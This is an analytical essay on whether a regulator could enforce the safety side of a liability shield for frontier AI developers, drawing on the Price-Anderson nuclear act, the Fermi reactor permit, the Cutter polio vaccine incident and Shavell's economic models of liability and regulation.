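# Whether any regulator could enforce the safety side of an AI liability bargain

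## What a liability bargain trades and what it needs from a regulator

A liability bargain is a law that limits an industry's exposure to lawsuits and in return subjects it to safety regulation. The United States made one for nuclear power in 1957 and another for childhood vaccines in 1986. Federal agencies already decided which reactors could run and which vaccines could be sold, so Congress could build each bargain on an existing licensing system. Some proposals would offer a similar exchange to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The benefit to the public would depend on whether an agency could make the developers follow the safety rules.

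Under a liability bargain, the law combines a liability shield, which caps, bars or redirects claims for damages, with safety conditions that a company must meet to get or keep the shield.

### How lawsuits deter, and what a shield removes

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them for money, called damages. Compensating victims is its visible purpose but a weak justification for the system. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that lawsuits use up a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, but it cannot make the company that creates the danger more careful.

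Suppose a company spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The expected total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whenever it causes an accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and the level of care that minimizes its cost also minimizes society's. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, the company pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the courts. If the courts set the standard correctly, the company meets it, because otherwise it would have to pay for the whole loss. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Shavell finds the same problem wherever courts have trouble including some kind of conduct in the standard of care, and gives research and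 development as an example.

A shield separates what a company pays from the harm it causes. A cap limits the damages the company owes, and a complete bar reduces them to zero. Victims can still be compensated, because a fund may pay them or the government may offer an indemnity, a promise to pay damages above what the company or its insurer pays. But money from a fund or the Treasury doesn't restore the company's incentive to take care. The shield also loses some of the information that lawsuits provide. A lawsuit starts with a person who knows about an injury, so no official has to look for it.

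Legislatures have reasons to accept these losses. Courts can misjudge whether a company took enough care, and a company that fears being wrongly found negligent may spend too much on precautions. It may also stay out of a business that would have mostly benefited other people.

### The nuclear and vaccine bargains

The Price-Anderson Act, the U.S. Congress' *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), made liability insurance and an indemnity agreement conditions of a reactor license. The license holder had to buy as much insurance as private insurers would sell, unless the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the license, accepted less. Under the indemnity agreement with the Commission, the government promised up to $500 million on top of the insurance, and the law capped liability at the sum of the two. Insurance is still a condition of every reactor license under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health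 and Welfare*, but for large reactors the industry now provides the money beyond the insurance. After a serious accident at any one of them, each owner can owe up to $95.8 million per reactor, before adjustment for inflation.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends injured people first to a compensation program funded by an excise tax on each dose. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court called the manufacturers' protection from lawsuits the "quid pro quo" for this program. Under the Act, a manufacturer owes no damages for side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper warnings. Courts presume that the warnings were proper if the manufacturer complied with federal drug law, unless it committed fraud during the approval process or deliberately withheld safety information from the government.

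### Preemption is a separate matter

People arguing about AI law often confuse the liability shield with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption can remove state safety rules, state lawsuits or both, and the two older bargains differ in which of these they remove.

In 1984 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the operator of a federally licensed plutonium plant could owe punitive damages under state law, even though states may not regulate the safety of nuclear plants. Congress meant to preserve the states' tort remedies when it barred them from regulating the industry, according to the legal digest ELR's summary of the ruling, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984). Nuclear operators therefore remained liable under state law, subject to the Price-Anderson cap.

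For vaccines, preemption is itself the liability shield. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the 1986 act preempts every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects. The act also forbids states to block any vaccine lawsuit it leaves open, so it preempts state-made shields too.

A federal law that stopped states from writing AI safety rules could leave every injured person's lawsuit intact, so developers would still face the deterrent of liability without state regulators. A federal cap on damages would remove that deterrent but could leave every state safety rule in place. A developer that obtained both would answer only to a federal agency, if one had the power to act.

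### When regulation does better than lawsuits

Whether an agency can make up for the lawsuits given up in a liability bargain depends on the activity. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

The party creating a risk usually knows more about it than a regulator does, which favors liability. A homeowner cutting down a tree, for example, knows more about the danger to the neighbor's garage than any official could. An agency that cannot tell one company's risk from another's has to set a uniform standard. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), that standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. But the agency can know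 more when assessing the risk takes special expertise, as with many health and environmental hazards.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is so large that whoever causes it could not pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) opens with the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. By the same logic, a utility with $100 million in assets may build a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on running it safely.

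Companies escape lawsuits when the harm is hard to trace, takes decades to appear or is spread thinly across many people. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. If a company pays for only one harm in four, damages of four times the harm restore its incentive to prevent harm. But this stops working once the multiplied damages exceed what the company owns, so liability fails when a harm is both large and hard to trace.

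Administrative cost, however, favors negligence liability over regulation. Courts examine a company's conduct only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check it whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this difference lowers the cost of enforcing a negligence rule.

Shavell's 1983 examples of losses too large for liability alone to control include nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects. This supports the regulatory half of the two American bargains, but not the shields. Shavell concluded that society generally does best to use regulation and liability together, and noted that, as a general legal principle, a company that meets the regulations can still be sued. In his numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and with regulation alone the best uniform standard requires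 $86.12 of spending on care. If the parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit already leads nearly all of them to spend more than that. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the threat leads none of them to spend more than the standard requires, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

A liability shield limits by statute how much a company can lose, just as a lack of assets limits it in that model. If the cap is low enough, the agency has to set its standard as if lawsuits did not exist, and if it sets the standard too low, nothing else makes the company do more.

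### A worked example

Suppose a company minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the probability of an accident times the smallest of three amounts: the harm, its assets and the legal cap. The 1983 model includes only the first two amounts; the cap is added here. An accident would do $100 billion of harm, the company has $20 billion in assets, and the law caps its liability at $1 billion. A $50 million safety measure would cut the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. In this example, victims always sue and win.

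| Point of view | Loss that counts | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 0.5% | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company without the cap | $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Company with the cap | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Without the cap, the company spends $50 million to save $100 million. With it, the same $50 million saves only $5 million, so the company skips the measure. Liability is imperfect even without a cap. A measure that cost $200 million and halved the risk would also be worth its cost to society, but the company wouldn't pay for it with or without the cap. And if victims managed to sue only half the time, the $50 million measure would save the uncapped company $50 million, exactly what it costs.

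Insurance does not solve this problem, because the insurer, too, can lose at most $1 billion. Even if it covered the whole capped amount and could see every precaution, it would take at most $5 million off the premium.

If an agency requires the measure, a company that ignores the rule saves $50 million on precautions and adds $5 million to its expected payments, so it comes out $45 million ahead before any fine. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $450 million, nine times the cost of the measure, to make compliance cheaper. If they catch half of all breaches, it has to exceed $90 million.

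### Six tests for the regulator

The models above assume a regulator that has decided what standard it wants and can enforce it. A real agency needs several things to do this, and each addresses a specific way the bargain could fail.

1. **Legal power over release.** In Shavell's model a company must meet the standard before it may engage in the activity at all. The real equivalent is licensing power, the legal authority to forbid an activity until the agency has approved it, and to suspend or revoke the approval. Fines alone are a poor substitute when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A cap also encourages companies to take on projects that they should not start, however carefully they would run them, and only a power to refuse deals with that.

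2. **Expertise.** The agency has to know which measure halves the risk and roughly what it costs. Without that knowledge it falls back on a uniform rule, or on whatever the company tells it.

3. **A written and testable standard.** An inspector must be able to compare what the company did with what the rule required and reach an answer that another inspector would also reach. If the condition says only that developers must take reasonable care, the old argument over negligence comes back, and the company cannot know in advance whether it has earned its protection.

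4. **Inspection and sanctions.** The $450 million figure depends on the detection rate as much as on the size of the fine. An agency that never looks cannot deter at any price, and one whose maximum fine is $10 million would have to catch every breach and would still fall $35 million short.

5. **Independence.** The company in the example would gain $45 million if the agency dropped the measure from its rules, and it can spend part of that on persuasion. Shavell acknowledged that interest groups shape the real balance between regulation and liability. Under tort law a company that wins over the regulator still has to face a jury. Once a shield is in place, the regulator's decision may be the only one that counts.

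6. **A clause that makes the shield depend on compliance.** If the company keeps its cap whatever it does, the agency's fines have to do all the work. If a breach forfeits the cap, the threat of a lawsuit returns for exactly the companies that broke the rules.

The sixth test can give companies a surprisingly strong incentive to comply. In the example, a company that complies has a total expected cost of $55 million, made up of $50 million for the measure and $5 million in expected payments. A company that skips the measure, and is certain to lose the cap if an accident happens, has an expected cost of $200 million. Compliance would still be slightly cheaper even if investigators could prove the breach after only one accident in four.

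Such a clause can even give a company more reason to take care than unlimited strict liability does. With $8 billion in assets and no shield, the company would save only $40 million by halving the risk, so it would not spend the $50 million. With a shield that it forfeits by a breach, it would face an expected cost of $55 million if it complied and $80 million if it didn't, so it would pay for the measure. Shavell had found the same effect in the negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. This is probably the best economic argument for a liability bargain, but it works only if there is a standard to breach and someone able to prove the breach. It also fails for smaller companies. Below $5.5 billion in assets, breaching costs a company less than complying, even if it is certain to lose the shield, so the agency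 would have to stop the breach before the accident.

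## How the Atomic Energy Commission tied indemnity to a reactor license

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons, and gave the government a monopoly over atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly and let private companies own reactors under AEC licenses. In 1957, Congress limited what those companies could owe after an accident and attached the limit to the license.

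### From application to operating license

A utility needed the AEC's approval twice, first for a construction permit and then, once the plant was built, for a license to load fuel and run it. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the utility first held long private meetings with the agency's staff, then filed a hazards summary report. The report described the reactor and its site, listed every known danger and estimated how much radioactive material an accident could release. It also had to cover earthquakes, drainage, weather and the people living nearby.

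This report grew out of a method the physicist Edward Teller and his safety committee had used for the government's own reactors. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Teller thought a single reactor failure could endanger a whole city, so designs had to be tested on paper. The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to build in equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident the designers had missed, they judged the safety analysis inadequate.

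The AEC's hazards staff reviewed each report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts that succeeded Teller's committee, reviewed it separately. Both advised the commissioners, who made the decision.

A company could start building before it had solved every safety problem. The AEC would grant a conditional permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk and that the company would supply the missing data later. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in 1956 that all the reactors in the agency's demonstration program would probably need conditional permits.

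The AEC let the public read parts of each application but withheld the staff's safety analysis and the advisory committee's reports. Anyone affected could request a hearing, but they had almost nothing to base a request on until the AEC issued the permit. They then had thirty days to make one.

The AEC's Division of Inspection monitored the reactor's construction, and the agency tested and licensed the people who would operate it. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had wanted to leave that testing and licensing to the companies, but members of Congress insisted that the agency do it. The government also kept title to all enriched uranium and plutonium, so a reactor owner needed the AEC's permission to possess fuel.

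### Indemnity as a term of the license

Manufacturers and utilities wanted protection from liability before going further with nuclear power. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, warned Congress in 1954 that the damage from an accident could exceed the assets of any company or insurer. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that by 1957 he was saying General Electric would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois unless Congress acted. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor near New York City but not load the fuel.

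Insurance companies pooled their money and offered about $60 million of coverage per reactor, four times the most they had offered any other industry. Their executives told the AEC that strict safety standards had to remain a condition of licensing, so the private insurance also depended on the regulator.

The AEC asked Congress for an unlimited indemnity above the $60 million because it saw no sound way to pick a ceiling. Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, and he did not want to give the industry an unlimited commitment. His staff director, James Ramey, proposed capping the indemnity at $500 million because that was halfway between zero and a billion.

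At first the committee's $500 million looked generous against the AEC's own estimates. Commissioner Willard Libby testified in May 1956 that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat would cause between $50 million and $200 million in property damage. But planned power plants were much larger. In June, Fields sent the committee new estimates that put the damage as high as $900 million for a plant with Dresden's electrical output, but the committee kept the $500 million figure.

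In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a much more alarming estimate of what a severe accident at a large plant could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory had prepared it at the Joint Committee's request. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the study's worst case as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The property damage alone was 12.5 times the $560 million that insurers and the government together would pay.

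In the scenario, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

The case for the cap depended heavily on the yearly probability of a major accident. At one in a million, the expected property damage is $7,000 per reactor per year, and the cap would hardly affect anyone's safety budget. At one in ten thousand, it is $700,000, of which only $56,000 falls under the cap. The owner would not pay even that $56,000 directly, since the insurers and the Treasury would cover it. The owner paid the government an annual fee for the indemnity, but the act based the standard fee on the reactor's thermal capacity,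 so a safer design of the same size got no discount.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, and its insurance and indemnity terms became section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act. A company that failed the Atomic Energy Commission's safety review could not get a reactor license or the liability protection that came with it.

The indemnity also gave designers, builders and parts suppliers the same protection as the reactor's owner, even though they held no reactor license. The AEC had decided in 1955 not to license reactor components separately, on the ground that they could do no harm until installed in a reactor. The agency could therefore regulate a manufacturer's design only through the utility that bought it.

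Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, had opposed the bill in 1956. He argued that it would encourage companies to gamble with public safety and pointed out that hardheaded insurers had refused to cover the whole risk. He wanted the government to build the early reactors itself, at isolated sites.

### How the AEC of 1957 did on the six tests

The AEC had strong legal power over whether a reactor could be built and operated. It could refuse a permit or license, suspend or revoke one it had granted, and withhold the fuel. It did not have to wait for an accident or prove in court that one was likely.

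The AEC had considerable expertise, but little of it was among its regulators. When the hazards staff joined the licensing division in 1955, it had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. A year later it had fourteen professionals and five clerks. The whole division, which also handled exports and medical isotopes, had 143 people at the end of 1955. To lead the hazards work, the AEC borrowed C. Rogers McCullough from the chemical company Monsanto. He continued to chair the advisory committee that was supposed to give a second opinion on his staff's work, which bothered some of the committee's members.

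Scientists at Argonne, one of the AEC's national laboratories, had deliberately run a small boiling-water reactor until part of its core melted, and had confirmed that steam forming in the core slowed the reaction. General Electric drew on Argonne's research for its own reactors. So the government knew at least as much about the technology as the companies it licensed, an advantage that few regulators have. But the laboratories' safety research came under the division that developed reactors, and the regulators could only ask that division for information.

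The AEC did worst at setting a written, testable standard. Its main licensing rule required that the applicant be qualified and that the plant not be "inimical" to health and safety. McCullough told Congress in 1956 that there were no standards yet by which to judge reactors, and that continued safety would take careful design, skillful operation and "a good deal of luck". The agency kept the rule vague because companies were proposing several kinds of reactor, and a detailed rule for one might have made no sense for another. Still, the AEC did not adopt general design criteria until 1971, long after water-cooled reactors had come to dominate the industry.

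The agency sometimes chose to leave a rule out. Its staff drafted detailed requirements for guarding and tracking uranium and plutonium that could be used in a bomb, but the commissioners thought them too burdensome. Harold Price, the head of the licensing division (not the congressman for whom the 1957 act is named), then argued for dropping them. He said the material was worth more than gold, so companies would guard it as carefully as banks guard gold. Strauss objected that an enemy could secretly collect enough for a weapon, but the commission went along with Price. Price had confused the company's loss with society's, since a company that lost some plutonium would lose only its market price, while the thief might be able to destroy a city.

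The AEC had inspectors, but its sanctions were either very severe or very weak. It could shut a plant down by suspending the license, or it could refer a case for criminal prosecution. It could not impose civil fines until 1969, and then Congress limited them to $5,000 per violation. A shutdown was very expensive for a utility, so the threat of one could deter serious violations, but it was hardly believable for minor ones, particularly from an agency that wanted the plant to succeed.

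After the AEC issued a license, nothing in the act made the owner's liability protection depend on following the safety rules. An owner who broke the rules and caused an accident kept the cap on liability. The AEC could revoke the license, but that would not restore the victims' claims above $560 million.

The AEC's most obvious weakness was its lack of independence, because the 1954 act required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. To attract utilities, the agency offered them free research in its laboratories and waived charges for the use of fuel for seven years. Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth. The licensing division itself helped companies enter the business, and one of Price's two deputies worked mainly on promotion. Democrats on Congress's Joint Committee added to the pressure by threatening to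 make the AEC build reactors itself, because they thought private companies were moving too slowly.

### The Fermi reactor

The most important test of the AEC's independence began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company was a group of utilities led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison. The utilities planned to name the plant after physicist Enrico Fermi.

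The Fermi reactor was to be a fast breeder, which makes at least as much new fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry away the heat. The only American reactor that had shown breeding to be feasible was a small experimental one in Idaho. It produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity, while Fermi was planned to produce 100. Part of the Idaho reactor's core had melted during an experiment two months before the company applied.

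The advisory committee reported on June 6, 1956 that it had found no evidence the reactor would be unsafe, but had too little information to be sure it could operate at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. The members also doubted that the company could get the missing information before the reactor's planned opening, even if the AEC expanded its own research. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the review of the Fermi design, was about 95% confident that the research would settle the committee's doubts, but he told the AEC that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%.

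In a later letter, Brooks wrote that his greatest worry was that nobody had built a prototype. New technologies always bring surprises, he wrote, and an apparently trivial detail can turn out to matter for safety. Experiments could answer the questions the designers had thought to ask, but only a working prototype was likely to reveal the ones they had missed.

The AEC did not publish the report, but its conclusions became public during budget hearings in late June. Strauss, under attack for the slow progress of private reactors, told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the plant. The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray read the advisory committee's conclusions into the record to show that the agency needed more research money.

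Senator Anderson asked for the full report, but the AEC offered it only on a confidential basis, and he refused those terms. The AEC turned down the governor of Michigan altogether, but Harold Price had given the company a copy in mid-June.

The company amended its application in July and promised to carry out many of the experiments that the advisory committee wanted. Price's staff agreed with the committee about what was still unknown but was more hopeful about finding the answers. At the start of August, the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting might delay a very important program. The AEC issued the permit on August 4, in time for the groundbreaking.

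The majority argued reasonably that a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the company was risking only its own money until the AEC issued an operating license. McCullough thought the AEC had not gone against his committee's advice, because it had tied the permit to further research. But refusing the operating license would become harder as the company spent more.

Three labor unions with many members in the area asked for a hearing, which ran from January to August 1957. The commissioners were reviewing their own decision and refused to suspend the permit during the hearing. In December 1956 Price had warned the AEC's consultants in writing that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to prosecution. Fields narrowed the warning in late January, after the hearing had started. Because the AEC controlled most of the country's nuclear work, few experts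 would risk offending it, and none testified voluntarily for the unions.

The AEC upheld the permit. A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. The Court held that the AEC could allow construction on a preliminary finding and leave the final judgment on safety to the operating license. Justice William O. Douglas warned in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's.

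Fermi started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the core melted. The accident injured nobody, so it does not prove that the permit was reckless, but it was the kind of surprise Brooks had described ten years earlier.

### What Congress got in return for the shield

The dispute over Fermi changed the Price-Anderson Act while Congress was still considering it. Anderson wrote amendments that gave the advisory committee a permanent place in the law, made its reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to the indemnity bill, which the agency badly wanted.

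This may be the best evidence in the nuclear case that a liability bargain can improve regulation. The industry and its promoters in government needed a liability shield from Congress, and Anderson used that need to get reforms they would otherwise have fought. This worked only because Congress had not yet granted the shield.

The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. An independent regulator in 1957 would therefore have had less expertise. The same commissioners continued to oversee both promoting and regulating nuclear power, but the AEC separated the two jobs internally. In 1961 it took the regulatory staff away from the general manager and had the staff's director report to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved the staff to a different building.

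### The cooling hearings and the end of the AEC

By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors with about five times Dresden's output. If one lost its coolant, the melting fuel might break through the containment, so safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. In 1970 and 1971, engineers at the AEC's Idaho site tested this approach on a small model and found that much of the water never reached the core.

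The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971. Opponents of nuclear power challenged them in one licensing case after another, so the agency decided to settle the matter in a single national hearing. The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Under questioning, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the calculations behind the rules. For most of this time, the division that developed reactors still controlled the budget for safety research.

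The hearings did lead to a better rule. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and specified how companies had to calculate the temperature. An inspector could check an application against that limit, which nobody could do with "reasonable assurance". But the rule came sixteen years after the liability shield, and by then the agency had lost much of its credibility.

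The AEC's handling of accident estimates had also hurt it. The original WASH-740 report did the agency a great deal of harm, and Time magazine thought it had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. Brookhaven updated the report in 1965 and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in property damage, but the AEC did not release the work until 1973.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency took over the development of nuclear power. The NRC's *History* calls the AEC's goal of protecting the public without holding back the industry difficult to achieve. By the time the industry had a regulator with no duty to promote it, the AEC had licensed dozens of reactors, all covered by the liability shield.

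### The shield and the regulator today

In 1975 Congress began moving the cost of a serious accident from the government to reactor owners, and since 1982 large power reactors have had no government indemnity. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the liability cap at about $16.3 billion per accident, and each owner owes up to $165.9 million per reactor. Because owners share the cost, they have a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. But the $7 billion damage estimate in WASH-740 would be roughly $80 billion in today's prices, about five times the cap.

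Congress has renewed the act several times. In 2021 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommended only modest changes, and in March 2024 Congress extended the act for forty years, to the end of 2065.

The regulator has been changing much faster. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. He then signed Executive Order 14300, which applied only to the NRC. It required the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. It also required the commission to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which restores part of the AEC's old double role. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners.

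Supporters of these changes think the NRC had become too slow. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank in Washington, says the revision aims to make the agency's work faster, more efficient and more consistent. Delay does cause harm, and the NRC might meet a deadline simply by working better. The deadline matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it was for Fermi in 1956. The NRC can still refuse the application in such a case, but refusing will be harder for a commission that answers to the White House for its speed.

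The liability cap will last until 2065 unless Congress changes it, whereas a president can alter much of the NRC's work by executive order. Anderson's amendments have proved more durable than the rest of that work. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but only to the minimum needed for its legal duties, which date from the 1957 act.

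## How vaccine regulators stood behind the 1986 liability shield

Vaccine manufacturers had been working under federal licenses for more than eighty years when they got their liability shield in 1986. Their regulator had already let one disaster happen and had rewritten its rules because of it. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, got their shield in 1957, before any large commercial reactor was running in the United States.

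### Licenses, inspections and the release of each batch

In 1901, diphtheria antitoxin and smallpox vaccine contaminated with tetanus killed children in St. Louis and in Camden, New Jersey. Congress responded the next year with the Biologics Control Act, which covered vaccines, antitoxins and similar products. A company selling them across state lines needed a federal license for its plant, and government inspectors could enter the plant. After Congress rewrote the law in 1944, a company needed one license for the plant and another for each product.

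Vaccine regulators pay close attention to the plant because a vaccine comes from living organisms, and two companies following the same recipe can get different results. One company's results can also vary between batches, or lots, so the regulator added a third control, called lot release. For each lot, the manufacturer submits a protocol, a detailed record of how it made and tested the vaccine, usually along with samples. It cannot sell the lot until the regulator releases it. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, licensed a reactor to run for decades.

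The law also required evidence from patients, but the standard was loose until the 1960s. Today a company tests a new vaccine on progressively larger groups of people before it applies for a license, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find the product "safe, pure, and potent".

### The Cutter incident

In 1955 the Laboratory of Biologics Control, a small part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was responsible for all of this. That spring it had to decide on Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. The vaccine had just been through a very large field trial. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), each lot used in the trial had to pass safety tests in the manufacturer's laboratory, in Salk's and in the government's. Of the first six lots that the government tested, two contained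 live virus, and two more had failed the manufacturer's own tests.

The trial used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories of California had also made lots that passed the tests, but the organizers left them out to reduce variation.

On April 12, 1955, the trial's director announced that the vaccine worked. The government licensed six manufacturers that day, including Cutter, and by the next day the government had released thirteen lots, four of them Cutter's. The companies had been sending in protocols and samples since January, so some of the review was done before the announcement. But regulators no longer required every lot to pass tests in three laboratories, and they released most lots based on the manufacturer's paperwork. They had finished their own tissue-culture tests for live virus on about half of the lots, and their monkey tests on six.

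Two weeks later, on April 25, the Public Health Service heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralyzed about a week after an injection of Cutter's vaccine. By the following evening it had reports of five more cases, all from California. On April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour. On May 7 the Surgeon General recommended suspending polio vaccinations nationwide while scientists inspected every manufacturer's plant.

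The evidence against Cutter's vaccine was strong. By late May, doctors had reported 69 polio cases among roughly 409,000 people who had received it, a rate of 17 per 100,000. The rate was below 1 per 100,000 among the nearly five million people who had received the other companies' vaccines. In 43 of the 55 paralytic Cutter cases with complete records, the paralysis began in the injected limb. The virus also spread to the parents and siblings of vaccinated children.

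The final toll was higher. The CDC, the federal public health agency, attributes more than 250 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports that about 200,000 people were infected, of whom around 164 were paralyzed and 10 died.

### What the regulator had not checked

Cutter's lots had passed the required tests. The regulators' biggest mistake was asking manufacturers for protocols only on the lots they wanted to sell, which left out the lots they had thrown away. When investigators finally collected the full records, they found that live virus had often survived after the formaldehyde should have killed all of it.

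Suppose a company makes 90 lots of vaccine, 30 of which contain live virus, and its test catches two-thirds of the bad lots. The company discards the 20 lots that fail and submits the other 70, ten of which are dangerous. The regulator sees only the 70 clean records. If it also saw the 20 failures, it would know that the process was unreliable and that a clean test result was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

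The laboratory's inspectors had visited all six plants between July 1954 and January 1955, but these were general inspections required by regulation and did not uncover the problem. The government's technical requirements for the vaccine were only guides, although the Public Health Service said the companies had fully accepted them.

The government fixed much of this within three months. It turned the requirements into binding regulations, standardized how manufacturers took samples, and required more tests at two critical points in production. In June it replaced the laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards, still within NIH, with more senior scientists and better facilities. By July the division had assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants.

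The Public Health Service decided against repeating all the companies' tests in its own laboratories, arguing that repetition adds little to safety and that a regulator does better to watch the production process and find out how much each test can detect. This is a good argument when the test is weak. In the example above, a second laboratory using the same test on different samples might catch a few more bad lots, but it would not learn why the process was failing.

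Regulators in 1955 had licensing power and considerable expertise, and they still released a vaccine that paralyzed children. They failed mainly on the third and fourth tests, a written standard and inspection. But they could tell within two weeks that something was wrong, because paralysis is easy to recognize, doctors reported it, and each case could be traced to a manufacturer. They could also see what to change.

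The incident also changed liability law. *The Cutter Incident* recounts that a court held Cutter liable for the injuries even though it had not been negligent. Other injured people could hope to win against a vaccine manufacturer without proving negligence, and many more sued.

### The move to the Food and Drug Administration

The new division had its own conflict of interest because it belonged to a research agency that helped develop vaccines. Critics said its scientists cared more about research than about enforcing rules. One critic was J. Anthony Morris, a scientist in the division who doubted that influenza vaccines worked well and said his superiors had obstructed his research. Senator Abraham Ribicoff took up the complaints in 1971.

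The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1972 that the division had released influenza vaccine that its own tests showed was too weak. It also found that the division had not used its authority to remove ineffective products from the market. The government moved vaccine regulation to the FDA that July, and the agency began reviewing the vaccines already on sale.

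This was a smaller version of the reform that ended the Atomic Energy Commission two years later. In both cases the government took regulation away from an agency that also helped develop the product. The nuclear reform came seventeen years after that industry got its liability shield, while the vaccine reform came fourteen years before vaccine makers got theirs.

### Why Congress acted in 1986

The vaccine shield grew out of a crisis over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage in their children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, DTP manufacturers faced only nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual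 sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production trouble in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

Before vaccination became common, whooping cough killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants, and by the 1980s it killed about a dozen. The lawsuits driving manufacturers away may also have been mostly mistaken. Vaxopedia's *Have you heard the big news in the anti-vaccine world?* (2018), by a pediatrician, says that nobody ever showed that DTP had caused seizures or brain damage. If so, companies were being sued for harm they had not done, and they could avoid that cost only by no longer making the vaccine, not by taking more care. This is a much better reason for a shield than the nuclear industry had in 1957, when no one had yet sued over a reactor accident.

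### The compensation program

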